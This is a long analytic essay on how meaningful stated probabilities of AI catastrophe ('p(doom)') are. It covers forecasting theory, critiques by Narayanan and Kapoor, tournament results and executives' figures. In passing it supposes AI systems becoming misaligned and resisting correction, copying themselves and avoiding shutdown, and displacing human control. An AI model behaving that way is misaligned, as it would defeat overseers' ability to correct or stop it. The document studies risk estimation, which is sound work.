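Suppose a researcher who has studied AI risk for ten years puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and so does her neighbour, who heard about the risk on the radio this morning. Both consider catastrophe as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of ten, but new evidence should change their estimates by very different amounts.

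Suppose, for example, that the neighbour and the researcher are each estimating the share of marked balls in an urn they can't see into. The neighbour has seen 10 draws, one of them marked, and the researcher has seen 1,000, of which 100 were marked. Both use the share of marked balls so far, 10 per cent, as their estimate. If the next ball is marked, the neighbour's estimate rises to 2 out of 11, or about 18 per cent, and the researcher's to 101 out of 1,001, or about 10.1 per cent.

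In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New evidence can move a probability up or down, he argued, but it always adds weight. The statement "my p(doom) is 10 per cent" leaves out how the speaker would respond to different discoveries. The omission matters when someone has to decide whether to act now or investigate first, because investigating is worth more to a person whose mind it could easily change.

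Years of study don't guarantee that an estimate has much weight. The researcher may have spent her ten years reading arguments that nobody could test. Christiano had worked on alignment for years, yet he said his answer could double from one day to the next, which suggests that even a specialist's estimate can have little weight.

Also in 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or find them by counting, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. Casinos and car insurers deal with risk, while anybody estimating p(doom) faces uncertainty. Knight thought that business people have to make judgements under uncertainty all the time, and that profit is the reward for making them well, though people sometimes cite him as if he had shown that such estimates are pointless.

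Some experts express their uncertainty as a range. In 2023 Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, put his p(doom) at 10 to 90 per cent. Philosophers call a belief like this an imprecise probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee. Each member has an exact probability, and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. The members of Leike's committee would all put the risk between 10 and 90 per cent, but would disagree about where in that range it falls. Someone with the same range for an ordinary event would buy a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens for less than 10p, sell one for more than 90p, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Keynes thought that people can't always say which of two things is more probable, and the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* reports that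 the philosopher Brian Weatherson reads him as favouring some version of imprecise probability.

Some ranges describe which estimates a person considers reasonable, rather than the person's own estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, appears in lists of p(doom) figures with 10 to 90 per cent. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover, assuming powerful AI arrived very soon, below 10 per cent or above 90. He could hold that opinion while his own estimate was exactly 40 per cent.

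Giving a wide range is honest, but it often doesn't settle a choice. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 30 per cent. Leike's range includes values above and below that threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure. It would if the threshold were 5 per cent, because every value in the range is higher. A range settles such a choice only when the threshold lies outside it, and Leike's covers most of the scale.

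When different probabilities in his range favour different actions, Leike could adopt a rule for choosing between them. If he always uses the highest, he will act exactly like someone who believes 90 per cent. If he uses the midpoint, he will act like Irving, who gives 50. Both rules turn the range back into a single number. A comment on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* instead recommends robust decision-making, which means looking for measures that would work tolerably well across the whole range. This is good advice when such measures exist, and cheap tests of new AI models might be one. It is less useful for deciding whether to halt AI development, which could be a terrible mistake at the low end of the range and obviously necessary at the high end.

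Even an exact and correct probability does not describe what the event would look like. Harford repeats a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been right, but they had not thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10 per cent still wouldn't know whether to protect its power stations or its biology laboratories.

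### Scott Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, gives five arguments for putting percentages on events that nobody can repeat or easily model. His examples include a Mars landing by 2050 and AI destroying humanity this century, which he gives a 20 per cent chance.

Alexander first argues that numerical probabilities are convenient. Everybody agrees that an engineer may call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", but people would say the same of a landing on Pluto, or of a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which is far harder. A scale from 0 to 100 lets the engineer say how unlikely she thinks each one is. One objection is that the scale suggests more precision than she has. Alexander replies that the extra digits carry information when superforecasters use them, since events they call 23 per cent likely happen closer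 to 23 per cent of the time than 20. But that evidence comes from questions with known answers. It can't show that anyone can tell a 23 per cent chance of extinction from a 20 per cent one, so for AI his argument supports using round numbers.

Alexander also claims that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. He imagines a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose results somebody has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50 per cent in all three cases. If listeners want to know how much evidence there is, he says, they can ask. But a newspaper reader can't question Hubinger, and Keynes's point was that the amount of evidence should affect what people do next. After ten heads in a row, you should change your estimate for the biased coin but not for the fair one. Alexander is right about what the number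 means, but speakers who know their audience can't ask should also say how much evidence they have.

He then supposes that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 per cent. Events to which it gives 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time, other good forecasters come up with similar numbers, and an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better in the long run than one who guessed. If the number works in every way like a probability of impeachment, he sees no point in denying that it is one. He says that anyone who objects to the word can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

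This is a very good answer to people who think that one-off events can't have probabilities. But Samotsvety's 17 per cent is special mostly because of the group's record on settled questions, and nobody has a record on human extinction. Alexander could reply that an untested thermometer still gives a reading in degrees. A p(doom) would then still mean something, but the oil trader's reason for relying on it wouldn't apply.

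Critics also complain that people quote probabilities instead of giving their reasoning. Alexander answers that a probability is the result of reasoning. He compares citing Bengio's 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because both tell listeners that knowledgeable people have arguments they may want to read. But climatologists largely agree, and they have measurements. Anyone who cites Bengio's 20 per cent can expect to hear LeCun's 0.01 per cent in reply, and then both sides have to discuss the arguments anyway.

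Finally, he considers whether AI is too poorly understood for people to assign probabilities to its outcomes. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing at all should say 50 per cent, and that people object to that number only because they know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

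The step from knowing nothing to 50 per cent is the weakest part of Scott Alexander's case. An even split between two possibilities, that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, gives a 50 per cent chance that it kills everyone. That chance falls to about 33 per cent if the split is between three possibilities: AI kills everyone, AI rules over living humans, or humans stay in control. Someone who knows nothing has no basis for choosing between the two lists. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode that responds to all five of his arguments, also attacks his use of 50 per cent, and says it is not defending frequentism.

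Alexander doesn't need that step, since everyone knows something about AI. But what people know may not lead them to a single number. Alexander says that if you "land at some specific point", you may as well name it, but Leike did not arrive at a specific point.

Some critics would make decisions without numerical probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani recommends proposing possible actions, criticising them, and repeating this in proportion to the importance of the decision until one idea survives best. This is a sensible way to organise a discussion, but one of the first criticisms of an expensive safety measure will be that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and the participants will then have to discuss how unlikely it is.

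### Stating a number to show which side one is on

Other sceptics think a p(doom) mainly shows that the speaker belongs to a group or takes AI risk seriously. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King half-remembers a joke that people can be refused entry to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile" if their figure is too low. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, and wonders whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates helps people start serious conversations about AI or avoid them.

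He also retells a story about a forecast that had nothing to do with belief. Louis XI of France had decided to execute his astrologer, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by replying that he would die three days before the king.

Unlike the astrologer's statement, most statements that send a signal can also express what the speaker believes. A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation is dangerous may want to seem careful and also believe the warning. A high p(doom) can show that somebody is serious about AI risk only if listeners assume that the person means it.

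We can test whether a person believes the figure they give. It should change when important evidence arrives, be roughly the same in an anonymous survey as in public, and have some connection with how the person lives and votes. A figure can pass these tests and still be somewhat distorted. In a group that admires high numbers, people who would say 3 per cent may keep quiet, and the others will then hear fewer reasons to lower their own estimates. That is a reason to give figures from such a group somewhat less weight, but not to ignore them.

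In a debate between Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 per cent and Ball put his below 0.1. These estimates made it obvious which side each man was on and largely explained why, since people who disagree this much about the danger have good reason to want different laws.

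## Whether the figures are reliable enough to act on

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, think a government choosing between the laws Tegmark and Ball want should not rely on either man's figure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers. They reissued the essay in October 2026 and said the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

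Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. A forecaster can support a probability by pointing to past cases (induction), by deriving it from an accepted theory (deduction), or by asking people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory to derive a probability from, and that nobody has a record of judging such events well.

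Their last premise is that a state owes a justification to people whose freedom it limits, and that this justification should not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who would lose from this restriction could fairly ask what the government's 10 per cent estimate is based on.

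The two authors nonetheless largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they think forecasts of AI risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI. Both authors think the numbers mislead people, but they do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead.

### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reference classes, the sets of similar past cases people use to estimate frequencies, are always somewhat arbitrary. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which the insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, but Philip Tetlock thinks even the strangest of them belong to some class. In a passage Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he considers whether Greece would leave the euro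 in 2015, which no country had done before. A forecaster could treat this as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often each happens.

This is a good reply for political events, which superforecasters have predicted well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was. They think none of the events people have compared it with, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

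A worse problem may be that the available comparisons suggest very different chances of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, while the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Someone who forecasts hundreds of political events can learn which kinds of comparison tend to work, but nobody can do that for the arrival of a cleverer species.

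Governments have to plan for other hazards that have very little history. In the 1990s, the American government asked a panel of volcanologists to judge the chance of an eruption disrupting a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nuclear war is a closer parallel. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton. Acton compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 presidential election from only the contests held before 1804. He thinks people should try anyway, because trying makes them ask useful questions, such as how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds.

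These precedents show that a government can reasonably consult experts when there are too few past cases to calculate a probability, but not that it should rely heavily on the resulting number. AI forecasters also have less evidence than the volcanologists, who could date old eruptions near the site, or people who study nuclear war, who can examine one wartime use and several close calls.

### Theory

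Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation should hit Earth, though they have never seen it happen. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extend the pattern to larger ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

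Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show what is missing for AI. The nearest equivalents they mention are estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. These estimates assume that it would need about as much as a human brain, and make further assumptions about how much a brain uses. Even a perfect estimate would leave open whether people could control such an AI. Carlsmith's six steps cover control, but he had to rely on his own judgment for the probability of each step.

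The Automatic AI Risks Outlook comes closest to the astronomers' method because it makes checkable forecasts of small AI disasters. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal explains why small disasters may reveal little about large ones. AI has caused too few deaths for a good trend line, and a line drawn through them would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. It would also describe only today's technology. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, whereas a chatbot that gives someone fatal medical advice has little in common with a system that takes power from humanity.

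Hardly anyone claims to have a theory that gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, so this premise is the hardest to dispute. Defenders of the figures mostly argue that judgement can partly make up for the lack of one.

### Why nobody has a record

Hinton told CNN that such figures are gut feeling and, in a remark Axios also quotes, that anybody who gives them is "just making a wild guess". A guess can still be useful if the person making it has often been right. Harford describes how Tetlock made vague pundits accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

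Waiting also teaches very little if everyone lives. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036, another gives 10 per cent, and no catastrophe happens. The first had given 99 per cent to what happened and the second 90 per cent, so the evidence favours the first by

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1.

Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now favour the first by about 52 to 48. Even twenty independent cases like this would favour the first by only 1.1^20, or about 6.7 to 1.

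| What happens | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| One case, no catastrophe | 1% forecaster, by 1.1 to 1 |
| Twenty independent cases, no catastrophe | 1% forecaster, by 6.7 to 1 |
| Twenty independent cases, one catastrophe that people survive | 10% forecaster, by 1.6 to 1 |
| Extinction | Nobody is left to score the forecasts |

Observing twenty decades of AI development would take two centuries, and the decades would not be independent cases, because whatever made one decade safe would probably help make the next one safe too.

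Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record on other questions makes someone's estimate of AI catastrophe reliable. They give the example of an accurate election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her skill at forecasting elections is not a reason to believe that prediction.

They also argue that ordinary records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1 per cent. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. It would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier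 score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration, but that depends heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a chance below 1 per cent, and the forecasters never answer the same question. Suppose instead that both forecast the same thousand independent events, each with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and that one of the events happens. The better forecaster said 0.1 per cent each time and the other said 1 per cent, so the evidence favours the better one by

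(0.999 / 0.99)^999 × (0.001 / 0.01) ≈ 840 to 1.

Asking forecasters about many rare events, such as factory explosions or bank failures, could show which of them exaggerate the probability of rare events. This would be well worth doing, but it still wouldn't show who was right about AI, just as a forecaster's record on elections doesn't show whether they are right about aliens.

A forecaster's record also has to include failed predictions. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily and his reputation grew. An AI researcher who correctly predicted one breakthrough may similarly impress an audience that never hears about their other predictions.

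### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Because nobody can wait for the outcome to score these forecasts, some researchers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring*, a preprint by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If they expect the other team to work hard and reach a sensible answer, their best strategy is to do the same.

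Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. A lazy answer becomes risky if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and everyone expects careful people to reach the same number.

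The method did well in a randomised experiment on questions whose answers researchers could check. People rewarded for predicting each other's forecasts were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. They converged on recommendations that, according to Karger and colleagues, held up well in hindsight.

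Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but doubt that they apply to AI. Forecasters who worked hard on a question about Covid could get closer to the truth because they had infection rates and earlier epidemics to study. If there is little evidence about extinction from AI, extra work may not help. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring and published the medians, so forecasters can now start from those medians when guessing what others will say. The estimates might then move closer together without becoming more accurate.

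This seems right. Reciprocal scoring rewards effort and discourages people from saying something outrageous, but it cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares.

### How forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

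Accuracy on these questions did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between short-term accuracy and participants' estimates of the various existential risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants gave estimates for the end of the century that were similar to everyone else's.

Forecasters did particularly badly on AI. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each group had given to what later happened.

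| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 | 25 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The medal result favours the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. That is stronger evidence for choosing between them than a decade without catastrophe would be for choosing between the 1 and 10 per cent forecasters, but it bears only on the two groups' skill at predicting AI's abilities. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did in 2024, so neither group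 simply expected too little of technology in general.

These results weaken the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay that anyone who gives any weight to the estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters. The advice rests on their claim that specialists tend to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Superforecasters may still prove right about extinction, but they did worse than the experts on the AI questions with known answers.

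### Whether faster AI means a higher risk

Someone who was surprised by AI's progress has some reason to raise their estimate of its dangers. Hickman makes the related point that people who are consistently surprised by the pace may not be the best judges of whether AI is all hype. Experts in the 2026 panel estimated a much higher risk of catastrophe if AI improved rapidly than if it improved slowly.

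But many of the people with low estimates already expected very capable AI. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions were 80 per cent sure that people could build his type of system by 2070. If they had been certain, the product of their six answers would have been only a quarter higher. Their main reason for optimism was that people would stop a failure before it became total, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is very weak evidence against that. It does suggest that people may have less time to respond, which could justify a somewhat larger increase.

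In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute examined the disagreement more directly by having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, work through it for eight weeks. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, beginning by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4 came out.

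Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the median estimates were 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon things could go wrong.

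The Institute also asked the participants to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. On these figures, the two sides will probably still disagree almost as much in 2030.

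*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger tournament of 2022 had also failed to bring its two sides together, even though it rewarded good arguments. Evidence and debate normally reduce disagreement among well-informed people, so this failure is a strong reason not to treat any one group's median as the answer.

### Whether doing nothing also assumes a number

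A government that declines to restrict AI is also acting on a view about the risk, even if it never states that view. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the tournament's organisers argues that people who debate policy already rely on such implicit forecasts. Stating the forecasts at least lets others see where the disagreement is.

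Hickman applies this to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates", and she asks what range. A reader of the essay similarly objected that if governments should choose policies that help even when the risk is negligible, those policies should also help when the risk is high.

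Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on high estimates of the risk, because people use them to argue for limits on freedom. Anyone who demanded restrictions because the risk was low would have to justify the low estimate in the same way.

This is a reasonable principle for a state that wants to ban something, and many legal systems work in a similar way, but it is not evidence of how likely the danger is. It also assumes that leaving developers alone imposes nothing on other people, which their critics deny. Véliz, who is very sceptical of predictions about AI killing everyone, compares the situation to the 2008 financial crisis because the people making the decisions don't carry most of the risk. Someone who never agreed to that risk could equally demand a justification from developers, who have no better theory or reference class to show that the risk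 is small.

The legitimacy argument is therefore strongest against costly restrictions justified only by a p(doom) estimate. It is weaker against modest requirements, such as making a company test a system and publish the results, because the government can defend these by pointing to harms that have already happened.

### Imprecise, biased or useless

Critics often move quickly between calling the figures imprecise, biased or useless, but the evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

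The figures are imprecise. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using two numbers instead of one to show this. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that you can't see. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET calls these lower and upper bounds Belief and Plausibility. The gap between them shows how much a person doesn't know, which a single figure such as 40 per cent would hide. For AI risk the gap would be very wide, and someone would still have to judge what the two numbers should be.

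Bias is harder to establish, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. They think self-selection affects forecasting groups as well as AI safety researchers, and that members then see little evidence that could correct the beliefs they came with. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range.

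The argument about scoring is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. She gets the best score, on average, by saying 0.505 per cent, the mean of the two. That is far above the lower number, but it is the right probability for her to act on, so the scoring has not distorted her forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote that such scores reward the mean, though they suggest that the median may better match what we think of as her true belief.

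Some estimates may also be too low. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress, and people who multiplied the probabilities of separate steps tended to get a lower figure than they would have given directly. Véliz says that what people want affects what they predict, and that some executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to suspect underestimation less persuasive and set them aside because of the burden of proof. But a reader who wants to know the risk still has to consider them, and nobody has measured how far the errors in each direction cancel out.

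Whether the figures are useless depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, in a country of 300 million people that will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. At the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, it would prevent

300,000,000 × 0.0012 × 0.1 = 36,000 deaths on average,

which makes it worth up to $360 billion. At the worried group's 20 per cent, it would be worth up to $60 trillion. A programme of tests costing $5 billion would be a bargain on either estimate, whereas a halt to AI development costing $5 trillion would be worth it only on the higher one. One of the sceptics in the Institute's study made a bolder version of this point, saying that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

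Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of calculation as dangerous because, with so many lives at stake, even an invented 1 per cent risk seems to justify enormous spending or a ban. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Their warning has some force. If the risk were one in a million, the same measure would save 30 lives on average and be worth only $300 million, so even the tests would cost too much. But anyone who put the risk that low would need a lot of confidence, because the technology keeps surprising forecasters.

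Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the estimates are useful even as a rough signal of concern. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times smaller. In their account, experts put exact-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers who read the numbers are left with vague fears again.

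Hickman finds it more useful to watch how estimates change. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while published articles still disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but the forecasters could follow Russian troops gathering at the border and learned the answer within weeks.

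Writing numbers down also lets readers spot inconsistent beliefs, as an example she invented shows, though probably not intentionally. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 per cent, but says that such an attack would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These estimates conflict, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's figure. Nobody could have spotted the conflict if the person had said "negligible" and "more concerned".

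Harford thinks forecasts can improve decisions when data are plentiful, as with traffic or the weather, but that accurate forecasts are unlikely in many other cases. He also worries that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. Tetlock accepts part of the criticism. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that anyone can act on. But they argue that even modest improvements in forecasting one to five years ahead could save a huge number of lives.

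A policymaker also needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and a p(doom) doesn't provide that. The example above assumed a measure that would remove a tenth of the danger. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make things worse, a restriction would do harm whether the risk was 0.12 or 20 per cent.

Questions about such effects need careful wording, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain using the example of mask mandates. People forecasting deaths with and without a mandate may give a higher number with one, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are already dying. Similarly, forecasters might give a higher chance of AI catastrophe in a future where governments restrict AI, since governments would be most likely to do that after something had gone badly wrong. The remedy is to ask for the risk without the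 measure and the risk if it took effect immediately, with everything else the same. A worried forecaster might say that mandatory testing would cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, and a sceptic might say from 0.12 to 0.11 per cent, but both might still rank testing above the same alternatives.

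## How AI executives state the figures and what they use them for

Some of the best-known p(doom) figures come from the people who run AI companies, whose own decisions affect the risk.

### What they have said

In September 2025, a journalist asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied "I really hate that term" but then gave a number. The table compares his answer with what other executives have said.

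| Executive | Date and occasion | Answer | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | September 2023, to US senators | "Above zero" | AI "will kill us all" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Later reports call it his p(doom) |
| Elon Musk | 2024, summit in Saudi Arabia | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025, interview with Time | No figure | AI could be "terribly destructive" |
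| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | "Pretty high", no figure | The "underlying risk" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025, Axios summit | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | By April 2026 | 5–50% | p(doom) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026, to TMZ | "Very low", no figure | AI wipes out humanity |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026, to Fortune | "Not zero" | Human extinction |
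| Sam Altman | September 2026, to Fortune | No estimate, but 10% would be "unacceptable" | Human extinction by the end of the decade |

Amodei's 25 per cent is the only point estimate in the table. He has also given a range, as have Musk and Legg, and the others gave no number. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) quotes Ibrahim as saying that anything more exact than "not zero" would be "just me guessing".

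None of these executives gave a calculation with their answer. Amodei also gave a 75 per cent chance that things go "really, really well". His two figures add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably describing a rough impression.

Growiec and Prettner tried to show what calculations could lie behind such figures. They used four probabilities: that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned system later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). Then

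p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

To get close to Amodei's range, the two economists set the four values at 100, 30, 30 and 50 per cent, which gives about 20 per cent. For Musk they used 100, 80, 10 and 10 per cent, which gives about 15 per cent. They chose these inputs themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to the executives. Similar totals can again come from very different beliefs. Someone with the first set of values thinks humans will probably stay in charge, while someone with the second thinks humans will probably lose control to a machine that treats them well.

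People who repeat the figures also tend to attach them to worse events. Musk's 10 to 20 per cent was for AI going bad, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presents the same 20 per cent as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets Amodei's phrase as covering badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems" as well as existential risks, but that list is the journalist's, not Amodei's. Growiec and Prettner include Altman among the leaders who have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 per cent. But according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he would not give even a range when a reporter pressed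 him in July 2026, and said that anyone who could must be better at statistics or at predicting the future than he was.

By September Altman was more willing to discuss numbers but still wouldn't choose one. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year* (2026) reports that he didn't know how anyone could estimate the chance of extinction by the end of the decade. He said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies had to avoid taking a risk of that size, and that he believed they could. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, Altman can't know that OpenAI is keeping it below 6 per cent.

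Pichai gave Fridman a reason for optimism that doesn't require a low estimate of the risk. He said that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. This is plausible because people do respond to danger, but it works only if they notice the danger in time and enough of them don't assume that somebody else will deal with it. An executive who relaxes because he expects others to rally makes that response a little less likely.

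### What the figures are for

Executives most visibly use the risk to argue for rules or for a slower pace. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to introduce federal licences and outside audits for AI. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* says he warned that within six months to a year, AI agents could become capable of taking over parts of the internet. That warning is more useful to a legislator than his 25 per cent estimate, because it describes a specific danger and people can check by September 2027 whether such agents exist.

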